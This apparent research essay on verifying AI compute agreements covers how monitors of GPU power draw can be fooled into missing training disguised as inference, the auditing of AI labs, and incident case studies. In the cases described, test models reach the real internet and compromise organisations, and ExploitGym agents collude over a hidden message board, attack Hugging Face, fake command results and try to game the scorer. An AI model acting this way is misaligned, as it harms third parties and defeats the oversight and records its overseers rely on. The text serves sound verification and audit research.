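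When idle time was missing from the first set but present in the second, the threshold rose to accommodate it. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. An inspector would see the same result from a data centre that was keeping its promises. This failure could also happen without any cheating, if inspectors forgot to record one kind of work.

Kimpson tested the monitors on ordinary, undisguised training as a check. The correctly prepared monitor flagged all of it, while the broken one flagged 0.17%. Inspectors who occasionally seeded a known training job would have discovered the problem.

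The same check failed to expose another fault, in which a small amount of training contaminated the recordings used to set the monitor's threshold. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed a disguised job completely. Ordinary training is an easy seeded fault because it looks very different from inference, so detecting it is weak evidence that the monitor can detect training that an operator has disguised as inference. Inspectors would need seeded faults about as hard to detect as the violations they fear, so someone would have to keep inventing new disguises.

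### A good sensor for a different claim

The same kind of instrument may support one claim but not another. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much computing an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. The amount depends on how much energy each calculation needs, which the operator can change and the meter cannot measure. The same power reading is therefore consistent with very different amounts of computing.

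Their measurements on another type of GPU gave an upper bound on hidden work of 1.16 times the computing that the chips could do in the declared number format. The bound can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. It combines the worst value of every unknown, so it may be that no real schedule can reach it, but they also found that a schedule with the same total energy as honest work could hide at least 0.41 times the chips' capacity in the declared format. The bound falls to 0.059 only with the most extensive set of restrictions and a verifier who can repeat the declared work. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that would still leave room for as much hidden work as 5,900 chips can do.

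A power sensor may thus be good at detecting unfamiliar work but poor at measuring the amount of work. A treaty that limits total computing would rely on that measurement, so good test results for detecting unfamiliar work should not reassure its members. Kimpson and colleagues' result is also a rare published negative finding about a proposed verification mechanism.

### Testbeds under construction

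These experiments took place in controlled conditions, mostly on single chips. Several groups now plan to attack larger systems, but their announcements describe intentions more than results. Over 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on the meeting by the research non-profit FAR.AI, concluded that many of the approaches they discussed were not ready to deploy at scale. The event page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, lists adversarial evaluation of verification mechanisms among the unresolved topics.

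Lucid's plan is the most detailed. Lucid intends to fit two eight-GPU servers with equipment to verify where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded. The servers belong to a working cluster at a government-funded research institute, which Lucid does not name. The institute decides how to attack the equipment, and Lucid makes the repairs. The testers will try to falsify readings and signed statements, bypass controls on the network and tamper with the hardware. Lucid expects to have a tested system within 18 months. It says the system will not be good enough for a treaty, that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the equipment cannot detect chips outside the scheme.

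Lucid has also set targets in advance, which makes it harder to claim success regardless of the outcome, but some of them are weak measures of security. One is to estimate the amount of computation from power use to within 10% on standard benchmarks. Kimpson and colleagues' result suggests that an estimate could meet that target in honest use and still be far off when the operator chose calculations to distort it. Another is to repair every serious vulnerability that the testers find, which is easiest to meet if they find none. The plan would be stronger if it also stated how many seeded violations the testers will attempt and how many the system must detect.

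Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, is building a pilot of a different method on a rack of GPUs. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* explains that taps record network traffic and a verifier recomputes the work to check it. In August 2026 the firm's head, writing as tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, asked the UK AI Security Institute to review the pilot and, if possible, try to disguise training as inference. According to Lucid, Amodo's survey of the field reports that red teaming of recomputation has not started.

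Amodo has published measurements of one component, the memory wipe. A machine's memory could hold data from hidden work, so a verifier may want the operator to erase it. The operator fills the memory with data that the verifier can predict. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time for the operator to recompute them. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey estimates from tests on smaller equipment that the process would take about 43 minutes for one tray of a large AI system, or roughly a day if the tray's disks are included.

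These tests measured speed, and nobody tried to keep data through the wipe. The times in the original report did not account for part of a security requirement, and Amodo later published a correction. Timing the wipe would not have revealed that mistake, because a wipe that skips part of the requirement still finishes, probably sooner. An adversarial tester would have tried to pass the verifier's check without erasing everything.

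Other work is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway that would stop an operator from secretly sending results out of a data centre, and estimates that a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months. Lucid Computing's *ai infra field guide* offers researchers free space in a Californian data centre if they commit to publishing their findings, but the site has one cabinet and no guaranteed GPUs. None of these projects includes plans to attack all six layers that Baker and colleagues proposed.

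### Why the testers should be outsiders

In the detector studies, the people who built the detectors also devised the disguises. This is normal in early research, and the tests did find weaknesses. But people who design a mechanism with certain attacks in mind tend to test it against those same attacks.

Kimpson, an outsider, tested both published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector on new recordings and found problems with each. The version trained on disguises caught all three runs of a new kind of hidden training, but it also classified every recording of one ordinary stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's prompt, as training. The other version raised few of these false alarms but missed the hardest hidden run completely. Differences in how the two studies made their recordings may explain some of this, but nobody could have predicted either problem from the 97% accuracy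 in the original study.

That outside test was not fully independent either. Both studies used the same GPU model, hosted by Amodo, and the same type of probe, and Kimpson adapted Gargiulo and Kulp's choice of signal features to measure. If something about that setup makes training unusually easy to recognise, both results are too favourable.

Testers should be independent of both the builders and the auditors. An audit firm that has relied on a sensor for years would have a reason not to find it faulty, because it would then have to reconsider its past reports. Testers from one audit team could also give their colleagues hints about the seeded faults, or plant faults that those colleagues are good at finding. If a single group tests the tools of every audit team, all the teams will share any weakness it misses. Two groups should therefore attack the most important mechanisms separately,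 and an organiser could then compare the faults they find.

Lucid's arrangement separates builder from tester, but the tester is also the host. The institute's knowledge of its own cluster should help it to attack realistically, but it may be reluctant to disrupt its users or publicise weaknesses in its own security. A commercial data centre would have much stronger reasons for such reluctance, so it should not be in charge of testing the equipment that monitors it.

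There may not yet be enough qualified people to keep all these teams separate. In August 2026, Amodo's head estimated that only about 15 engineers worldwide worked full time on such verification technology, and that total spending had been below £15 million. He argues that serious red teaming needs people who have attacked and defended systems at the level of a national government. He acknowledges that his firm would benefit from more public spending, but the shortage he describes would explain why most published attacks come from the people who built the mechanisms. Governments have people with the necessary experience. Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to test whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. A similar exercise at a data centre could measure both what inspectors miss and what secrets they learn.

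### Pressure to withhold bad results

A startup that sells sensors may lose customers if it publishes a successful attack on them, and a government may prefer to keep the attack secret and use it against a rival. A sponsor can also mislead readers without falsifying anything. A mechanism that misses 10% of faults has about a 4% chance of finding all 30 seeded faults in a test. If the sponsor runs five such tests and publishes only the best, its chance of reporting a perfect score rises to about 19%, and a reader who calculates the usual bound on the miss rate will not know about the other four tests.

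Lucid and its host agreed to settle the rules for publication before testing begins and to publish the results whatever the outcome. To check that they keep this commitment, outsiders need to know which tests took place. The testers could publicly register each test beforehand, listing the claim being tested, the number of seeded faults and the date, but leaving out details that would help an attacker.

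Testers have good reason to delay publishing some findings, since describing an unrepaired weakness could help someone exploit it. They could give the builders a fixed period to repair it and then publish a summary whether or not the builders had finished. In the meantime, the testers would have to warn every audit team that relies on the mechanism, because those teams might otherwise keep signing reports based on readings that somebody already knows how to falsify.

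## Cases in which separate checks shared a weakness

Adversarial tests can expose a weakness in a check before anyone relies on it, but in the next four cases people found the weakness afterwards. Two concern AI companies in 2026, one concerns police laboratories hunting a murderer, and one concerns the approval of diesel cars. In each, several formally separate organisations relied on the same contractor, records, supplies or test.

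Publicly reported cases can show how a particular dependency defeated several checks, what exposed it, and whether separate selection, tools or staff would have helped. They cannot show how often separate checks share a weakness, because undiscovered failures go unreported. They also cannot show how many failures separation has prevented, because a fault that a second team catches early seldom becomes news.

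### One contractor and four AI developers

Irregular is a startup that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. In a typical test, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers inside a closed environment. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached the internet during Irregular's tests and compromised real organisations. Google later confirmed similar incidents in a test Irregular ran in May, according to a news report quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. OpenAI's incident with Irregular is separate from the attack on Hugging Face described below, which came from a test on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

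The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic names Irregular as its partner in all three incidents, the earliest of which date from April. Anthropic's instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither noticed until late July. The models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

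Meta also named Irregular. In a CNN report that Willison quotes, Meta's spokesperson attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave a model internet access. EDRM (2026), an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, classes both the Anthropic and Meta cases as configuration failures, with a caveat about the sourcing for Meta. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI also blamed a misconfiguration.

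The developers used the same contractor, and three of them described the same kind of cause, but this does not establish a single common cause. Irregular might have copied one faulty setting into every customer's tests, its staff might have made a similar mistake several times, or there might have been a separate misunderstanding with each customer. The cause is even less certain in Google's case, because Irregular's involvement does not explain why the model could reach the internet. To settle the question, an investigator would need the configuration of each test, the date of each change and the names of the people who approved it. Irregular published what it called key findings, but The Record found that they added nothing to the earlier disclosures and gave no total number of incidents.

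The companies also have reasons to describe the events differently. A developer looks better if its contractor made the mistake, while Irregular told Semafor that the events were not an escape from a sealed environment and that no issues remained open. Anthropic acknowledges failures on both sides, so its account seems the most useful for finding the cause. Either company could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards.

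### What would have caught the open connection

Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. On 23 July it started its review and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. The fault had gone unnoticed for about three months but took about a day to find, so it was probably not hard to detect. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected the intrusions either.

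Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The checks on the test environment also failed in any run that had an open connection the model never used, but the six do not include such runs. The resulting rate of about 0.004% is therefore not the failure rate of those checks.

Separate selection would not have helped much, because the developers were rivals and still used the same firm. If a different body chose each developer's auditor, those bodies might also choose Irregular, or firms that rent their test environments from it. Nobody would notice the overlap without comparing the lists of subcontractors.

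Whether separate tools or staff would have helped depends on the unknown cause. If one faulty template served every customer, separate test environments would have confined the damage to one developer. If the same people repeatedly made the same mistake, separate staff would have helped more. Neither would have prevented a fresh misunderstanding between a developer and a new contractor.

A simple adversarial test would have exposed the internet access in all these cases. Before each evaluation, someone other than the builder could have tried to reach an outside address from inside the environment. Someone who only read the test instructions would have wrongly concluded that there was no internet access, which was the assumption that needed checking.

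The models were not a reliable last check. In Anthropic's three incidents, one model continued after identifying its target as real, one concluded that the real internet was a simulation, and a newer one stopped. Google reported three cases and said that its model stopped in each. Anthropic warns that its incidents were not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

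When Anthropic published its account of the incidents, it was discussing an outside review with METR, whose staff had just begun investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR's experience of one case could help it with the other, but any weakness in its methods could affect both reviews. There are so few qualified investigators that separate companies can easily end up with the same one.

### Three investigations of the Hugging Face attack

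In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an AI safety organisation, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

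OpenAI published its technical report on the same day in August. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker. The three investigations differed in ways that matter for their independence.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the incident | Victim | Developer whose agents carried out the attack | Outsiders working by agreement with OpenAI |
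| Main evidence | Its own logs, with more than 17,000 recorded events | Its own systems and the agents' transcripts, plus information from Hugging Face | About 1.2 million message-board entries and 1,300 transcripts, all from OpenAI |
| Time | First report within days of the attack | About five weeks | Six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits |
| AI used in the analysis | GLM-5.2, on its own machines | Automated reviews of the models' recorded reasoning | Mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model |
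| Limits on the work | Could not see the agents' reasoning | Investigated its own conduct | Agreed list of questions; OpenAI could redact private information |

The investigations were less independent than the number of organisations suggests. Staff from METR and Redwood worked as one team and wrote one report, so the two organisations did not reach separate verdicts. OpenAI also engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its main findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI and its lawyers. OpenAI's report drew partly on the work of Wijk and colleagues, who did not see the report before publication.

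### What the victim's logs confirmed

Hugging Face provided the best independent confirmation. Its staff had concluded from their own logs that an autonomous system had carried out thousands of actions and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend, but they did not know which AI model was responsible. OpenAI later dated the intrusion to Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored outside the company. By OpenAI's account, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in its own response, and its staff had independently found the address of an OpenAI system. The two companies had started from opposite sides of the same event with different records, so one mistake is unlikely to have produced this match.

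Hugging Face's tools were separate partly by accident. Its staff first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the analysis because it involved real attack data. They then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. Every team that had only the blocked models would have been unable to continue.

Hugging Face could confirm what happened on its own machines but not how many agents took part, how they cooperated or why. Both August reports relied on OpenAI's records for those questions. Wijk and colleagues attributed about 95% of the agents in the attack to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also concluded that the research model was mainly responsible. This agreement is a useful check on how each team read the evidence, but it could not reveal errors in the records.

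The outside investigators tested whether the records were complete. They chose 100 random messages from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for whoever wrote them. The search identified the author, or the agent whose program had probably sent the message, in 99 cases. If those identifications were right, the transcripts covered whoever wrote at least about 95% of messages, with 95% confidence. The test could not detect messages missing from the copy of the board that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI estimated that this copy held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same service, but the investigators did not check that estimate carefully.

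### How access changed the findings

The investigators' account changed greatly as they received more data. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more. After the second visit, the investigators worked out that these covered only a minority of the agents' activity, and OpenAI checked and put the share at roughly 30%. On the third visit, they received about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple search, which overlapped with the earlier ones.

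The outside team discovered only after getting wider access that some agents had altered the recorded results of their own commands. An earlier automated search for deception had missed this. The team had also mistaken PHASEONE, part of the name of an agent that organised much of the work, for a stage in a project. A second outside team with the same 80 transcripts could easily have made the same mistakes, so wider access probably helped more than another team would have.

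OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice to address the gaps they had described. But OpenAI, the company being audited, still decided whether to fill those gaps. When the investigators proposed a broader collection of data after their first visit, OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data because reconstructing the full set would have taken substantially longer. It provided most of what they wanted after their second report.

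The AI used for the analysis was a more obvious shared dependency. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search more material than they had time to read, even though some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for shared components, that part of the analysis would score 0 for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators checked passages by hand but say they had to defer to the AI to a substantial extent.

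A model from another company could have repeated the most important searches. Hugging Face's experience suggests that the investigators would have needed a model that did not refuse such material. OpenAI would also have had to let that model read confidential transcripts. Planting a few altered records among the transcripts would have shown how many each model missed.

### Questions that OpenAI left outside the review

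OpenAI set the period the outside investigators would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The seven questions they agreed with OpenAI did not cover its safeguards, its response or its plans to prevent another attack. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they considered how their conduct might affect companies' willingness to invite investigators in future, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

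Some of the most relevant evidence for assessing OpenAI's controls fell outside the agreed scope, and an outside appointer could have chosen a wider one. By OpenAI's account, one of its internal teams saw agents using a message board in May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff connected the activity to an ExploitGym test and an improvised message board but advised that the test could continue. Another team investigated a compromised internal service on 5 July. OpenAI repaired what it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

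Several people involved in these checks saw part of the fault, but nobody put the parts together in time. More monitoring teams might have produced more warnings without changing the decision. An outside team with authority over the whole investigation could have examined why the warnings had so little effect. The public has only OpenAI's account of those warnings.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants such investigations to cover the root causes of the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

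### Where the reports disagree

The teams disagreed about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to cheat by finding the answers to the test. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), also describes cheating, by an agent that had inferred the platform might hold the test's reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already believed their tasks were impossible, so a list of answers would have been of little use to them.

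The three accounts differ partly in emphasis, since all of them describe cheating. But the difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more securely would do little about agents that were trying to deceive the scorer. OpenAI and the outside investigators could both read the agents' reasoning, so their disagreement probably comes from interpretation. Hugging Face had to infer the motive from what the agents did. A single joint report might have hidden the uncertainty about motive.

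The reports also differ on whether the agents succeeded in altering records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found false command results in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%, though all were small tests and easy to recognise. The two statements may refer to different logs. This matters to an auditor because a transcript that an agent can alter is weaker evidence than a log it cannot reach. Auditors should settle the question by examining the logging systems rather than by comparing the reports.

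### The woman on the swabs

In April 2007, somebody shot two police officers in Heilbronn, in southern Germany, killing one and severely injuring the other. Investigators found traces of a woman's DNA on the patrol car. Police had already found the same DNA at other crime scenes, and by early 2009 they had linked it to about 40 in Germany, Austria and France, including scenes of murders and burglaries. Newspapers called the unknown woman the Phantom of Heilbronn.

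The DNA belonged to a worker who had nothing to do with the crimes but had handled the cotton swabs before they reached the police. The swabs were sterile, but sterilisation kills microbes without necessarily destroying DNA.

The laboratories belonged to different police authorities and had different staff. They could reach the same wrong conclusion without making any analytical error, because the DNA really was on the swabs. Each new match seemed to strengthen the case against one exceptionally active criminal. This inference would have been reasonable if the laboratories had bought their swabs independently, but they used the same supplier, so contamination could explain all the matches.

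The mistake came to light when investigators who were trying to identify a burned body tested fingerprints on a male asylum seeker's old application and found the woman's DNA profile. When they repeated the test with another swab, the profile did not appear. There was an earlier clue in the locations of her supposed crimes. Bavaria had no matches, although it borders several of the places where the profile appeared, and its police used swabs from a different source.

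Appointing the laboratories separately or hiring more analysts would not have prevented the error. A second sample on a swab from another manufacturer probably would have exposed it, if somebody had compared the results. Testing unused swabs, like the blanks that accompany chemical weapons samples, could also have helped, but a few might have missed occasional contamination. If one swab in 100 carried the worker's DNA, testing 20 unused ones would have had only an 18% chance of finding it.

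The Heilbronn error was a shared false alarm, whereas most of the earlier calculations concern shared misses. The false alarm led to a miss because police were looking for the woman instead of the killers. In 2011 investigators connected the shooting to a neo-Nazi group, the National Socialist Underground. AI audit teams could make a similar mistake if they all bought a test set with the same wrong answer key. They would agree that a safe model was dangerous, and their agreement would be more convincing because the teams had separate staff.

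A supplier can reduce such errors at the source. An international standard published in 2016 sets requirements for limiting human DNA in products used to collect forensic evidence. The standard makes contamination less likely in every laboratory that follows it, but a laboratory still needs another way to notice when a supplier fails to comply.

### The cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's emissions fraud was deliberate, unlike the contamination of the swabs. Regulators measured exhaust from new cars in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the test and kept nitrogen oxide emissions far lower during it than on the road.

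In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned a team at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable instruments. The team drove them on ordinary roads in California and elsewhere. One Volkswagen emitted about 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another about 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in the California regulator's laboratory.

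The shared weakness was that every official measurement took place under conditions that the manufacturer could predict. The laboratory's instruments were working properly, and nobody needed to bribe its staff. A regulator could have sent the cars to ten laboratories with different owners, equipment and employees, and all ten would have passed them. In the terms of Littlewood and Miller's theory, this fault had a difficulty of 1 for the standard test. Auditors would face the same problem with an AI model that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

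Separate selection did help indirectly, because Volkswagen had not chosen the university team and did not control which cars it drove or where. But its independence would have helped little if the team had repeated the laboratory test. The team's portable instruments were less precise than a laboratory's, and traffic and hills made its results less consistent. This hardly mattered because the difference between road and laboratory emissions was so large, but a smaller fraud might have gone unnoticed amid the ordinary variation between journeys.

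Diesel cars from several manufacturers polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, sometimes because the rules allowed it, so the road results alone did not prove fraud. Volkswagen at first offered technical explanations, and in late 2014 it recalled cars in the United States and said it was fixing the problem. California's regulator tested the repaired cars, found that they still exceeded the limit on the road and kept asking for an explanation. In September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models, Volkswagen admitted what it had done. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

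European officials had already been warned in 2011, when the European Commission's own research centre published road measurements in which diesel cars emitted several times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Those measurements did not identify Volkswagen's software, and the European Union did not make a road test binding for new types of car until 2017. California's regulators saw a similar discrepancy and made Volkswagen explain it.

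## How the three safeguards work together, and what they cost

Suppose a company runs a data centre with 20,000 AI chips. It has promised a regulator that for the next three months the chips will only run finished models, not train new ones. The following audit cycle uses separate teams, unannounced inspections and adversarial tests to check that promise. It needs an organiser, perhaps an office of the regulator, which manages the process but does no auditing itself. Nobody has run such a cycle in full.

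### One audit cycle

The regulator, the company's insurer and a group of its customers each appoint one team, so the company cannot fill every place with lenient auditors. The organiser compares the teams' lists of staff, subcontractors, software and AI models, and asks for changes where two lists overlap. The teams can still end up with a shared dependency if all three appointers ask the same expert whom to hire. Some overlaps may be unavoidable. For example, if only one laboratory can examine chips for tampering, the organiser should treat all results from that laboratory as one.

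Before seeing any evidence, each team writes down what it will examine and what would count as an alarm. It gives the organiser a fingerprint of this plan, as an operator does with its computing records, and keeps the plan itself secret. The company then cannot prepare for the tests, and the team cannot quietly drop a test that gives an awkward result. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices. Under this practice, the company could inspect a team's sensors for spying devices but would not learn which hours the team planned to study.

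Three teams with similar training may write much the same plan, even if the plans are kept secret. The organiser can therefore assign each team a different broad method and let it work out the details. One team repeats a random sample of the recorded computing work, another attaches its own sensors to the power supply and network, and the third interviews staff and compares the chips on site with the manufacturers' sales records. The teams then depend on the organiser's choice of methods, and all three will miss a violation that none of those methods can detect.

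Collecting evidence by separate routes protects the teams from a single falsified source. In *When Failure is an Option*, a study of backup systems in engineering, Downer (2009) explains that aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite for the same reason. Downer warns that such sources can still be related, because one storm may disturb several instruments. In the data centre, the records and the sensors might both take the time from the company's clock. If that clock is wrong, a hidden job may seem to match a declared one, so each team should bring its own clock.

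Each team also visits unannounced, at a random time, in case the company stops its training jobs whenever it expects inspectors. Because the teams visit separately, one obstructive guard cannot delay them all. But if all visitors have to register with the site's security office a day ahead, the company will learn of every visit in the same way. Giving standing passes to a large pool of inspectors, few of whom come on any given day, would reduce this problem.

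Meanwhile, testers from outside the teams run a few small training jobs, with a senior manager's permission, to see whether the teams notice. The organiser needs a sealed list of these seeded faults from the start. Otherwise, a company caught training a model could claim the job was part of the exercise. The teams' scores will depend on how imaginative the testers are and whether the manager keeps the secret.

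When each team finishes its work, it sends a signed report to the organiser and to whoever appointed the team. It does this before learning what the other teams found, so that it can't adjust its findings to match. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. That chance should come after the teams submit their reports, and the originals should stay on file. If the company commented on drafts, it could offer every team the same misleading explanation, or tell one team that the others had already accepted it. Emergencies must be an exception, so a team that sees somebody copying model weights should alert the organiser at once.

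The organiser opens the reports together, removes the seeded faults and lists the disagreements, so that nobody can hide a dissenting finding in a combined report. But every result now passes through the organiser. Downer explains that a system with backups needs a way to decide which part to trust, and that engineers cannot keep adding backups to the part that decides. In 1989 a British Midland jet crashed after its pilots responded to a failure in one engine by shutting down the other. An organiser would make a similar mistake by dismissing the only team that is right. The appointers can guard against this by repeating the comparison with their own copies of the reports.

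### Why the teams confer only after they report

If the measurement team sees an unexplained rise in power use and then hears that the records team found nothing wrong, it may decide that its sensor was faulty and leave the rise out of its report. If the other teams always follow whichever team speaks first, the three together miss as many violations as that team would alone. Each team may also assume that another is checking the difficult part.

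Once the teams have submitted their reports, discussing them can reveal what no team could establish alone. Suppose the measurement team has found a rise in power, the records team has found a gap in the records, and the interviewers have heard about an unscheduled night shift. Assume that each clue is four times as likely if the company is cheating as if it is not, and that the chance of cheating was 5% before the audit. One clue raises that to 17%, which might not justify an alarm. If the clues are independent, all three together raise it to 77%. The reports should therefore include weak suspicions as well as alarms. In the OpenAI incident, several people had seen parts of the problem, but nobody put them together in time.

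The clues have to come from separate causes. If routine maintenance caused both the rise in power and the gap in the records, counting them as two clues would overstate the case against the company. The teams are more likely to notice a shared cause when they meet, because each can ask how the others obtained their evidence.

The organiser then has someone who took no part in the disputed work repeat it with fresh evidence. This guards against false alarms and against explanations that merely sound plausible. During discussion, the most confident team may persuade the others, so a team should be allowed to change its conclusion only in writing, with the new evidence that led it to do so.

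### How many alarms should count

The organiser also needs a rule for when the teams disagree. Suppose each team misses 20% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of compliant cases. The table compares several rules, with independent errors and with errors correlated at 0.4. In the correlated case, a shared cause gives all the teams the same result, right or wrong, 40% of the time, and they err independently the rest of the time.

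| Rule | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team alone | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Act on any alarm from three teams | 0.8% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| Require two alarms | 10.4% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 2.4% |
| Require all three alarms | 48.8% | 0.01% | 37.3% | 2.0% |

Teams with correlated errors tend to be wrong about the same cases. If one alarm is enough, correlation causes more misses, because the other teams are less likely to notice what one has overlooked. It also causes fewer false alarms, because the teams' mistakes fall on the same companies. If the rule requires two alarms, correlation makes both kinds of error more common, because two teams are more likely to miss the same violation or accuse the same innocent company.

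Downer traces majority voting in engineering to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the result that most of them gave. The teams in the data centre differ from one another and receive different data, so a rule that requires two alarms will always let through a violation that shows up only in the power readings.

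Acting whenever any team raises an alarm misses the fewest violations, but a single alarm would be a poor basis for punishment. If 50 of 1,000 audited companies are cheating, three independent teams would flag nearly all 50 and about 136 innocent companies. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation before any penalty. In the meantime, the organiser can order steps that do the company little harm, such as preserving its records.

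Suppose the investigators wrongly dismiss 5% of the real violations and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. The whole process then misses 5.8% of violations and penalises 0.7% of innocent companies. Requiring two alarms, with no investigation, penalises the same share of innocent companies but misses 10.4% of violations. The improvement requires about 185 investigations for every 1,000 audits. It also requires good investigators, because if they dismissed 10% of the real violations, the process would miss 10.7%. If they relied on the same faulty tool that raised an alarm, they would probably confirm the alarm.

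### Sagan's warning about extra protection

The analysis so far has assumed that adding teams only increases the chance of finding a violation. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) challenged similar reasoning by experts who wanted more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that adding guards could inadvertently increase the risks they were there to reduce.

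One reason is that an extra part can add a new way for the whole system to fail. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the risk of an explosion rises by more than the risk of losing every engine falls. An additional audit team could similarly steal a model or introduce malicious software while it inspects the system.

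Another reason is what Sagan calls social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, applies this to NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, but it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that a smaller group would have been more likely to find the fault. The case fits the theory but does not prove it, since the reviewers might all have missed the fault through honest error.

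Finally, people may take greater risks because they feel better protected. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's account of the 1986 Challenger disaster. Managers at the firm that made the space shuttle's boosters at first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after an official reminded them that a second rubber seal would hold if the first one leaked. The cold weakened both seals. A developer might likewise release a more dangerous model because three teams had approved it, or ignore a whistleblower because it thought three teams were unlikely to all be wrong.

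Sagan's critics did not deny that these things happen. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such problems call for careful thought but do not show that adding guards is a mistake. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Protection peaks at about 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduced every guard's effectiveness to 85% of its previous level. Protection then peaked at about 92% with five guards and declined slowly. No public data were available to show which assumption was closer to the truth.

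Bunn also argued that having more guards can reduce some of the dangers Sagan described. A site with more guards can require two people to be present for any critical task, and a single traitor does less damage among twenty guards than among five. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, likewise thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, wrote that an additional component generally still makes a system less likely to fail, though usually by less than managers expect.

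In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Hiring more guards eventually made the site less secure because it let in more infiltrators while the capacity to supervise guards stayed the same. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Greater risk-taking left the site more vulnerable to infiltrators but did not reduce security by itself. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real guards, but they suggest that vetting and supervision should grow with the number of auditors.

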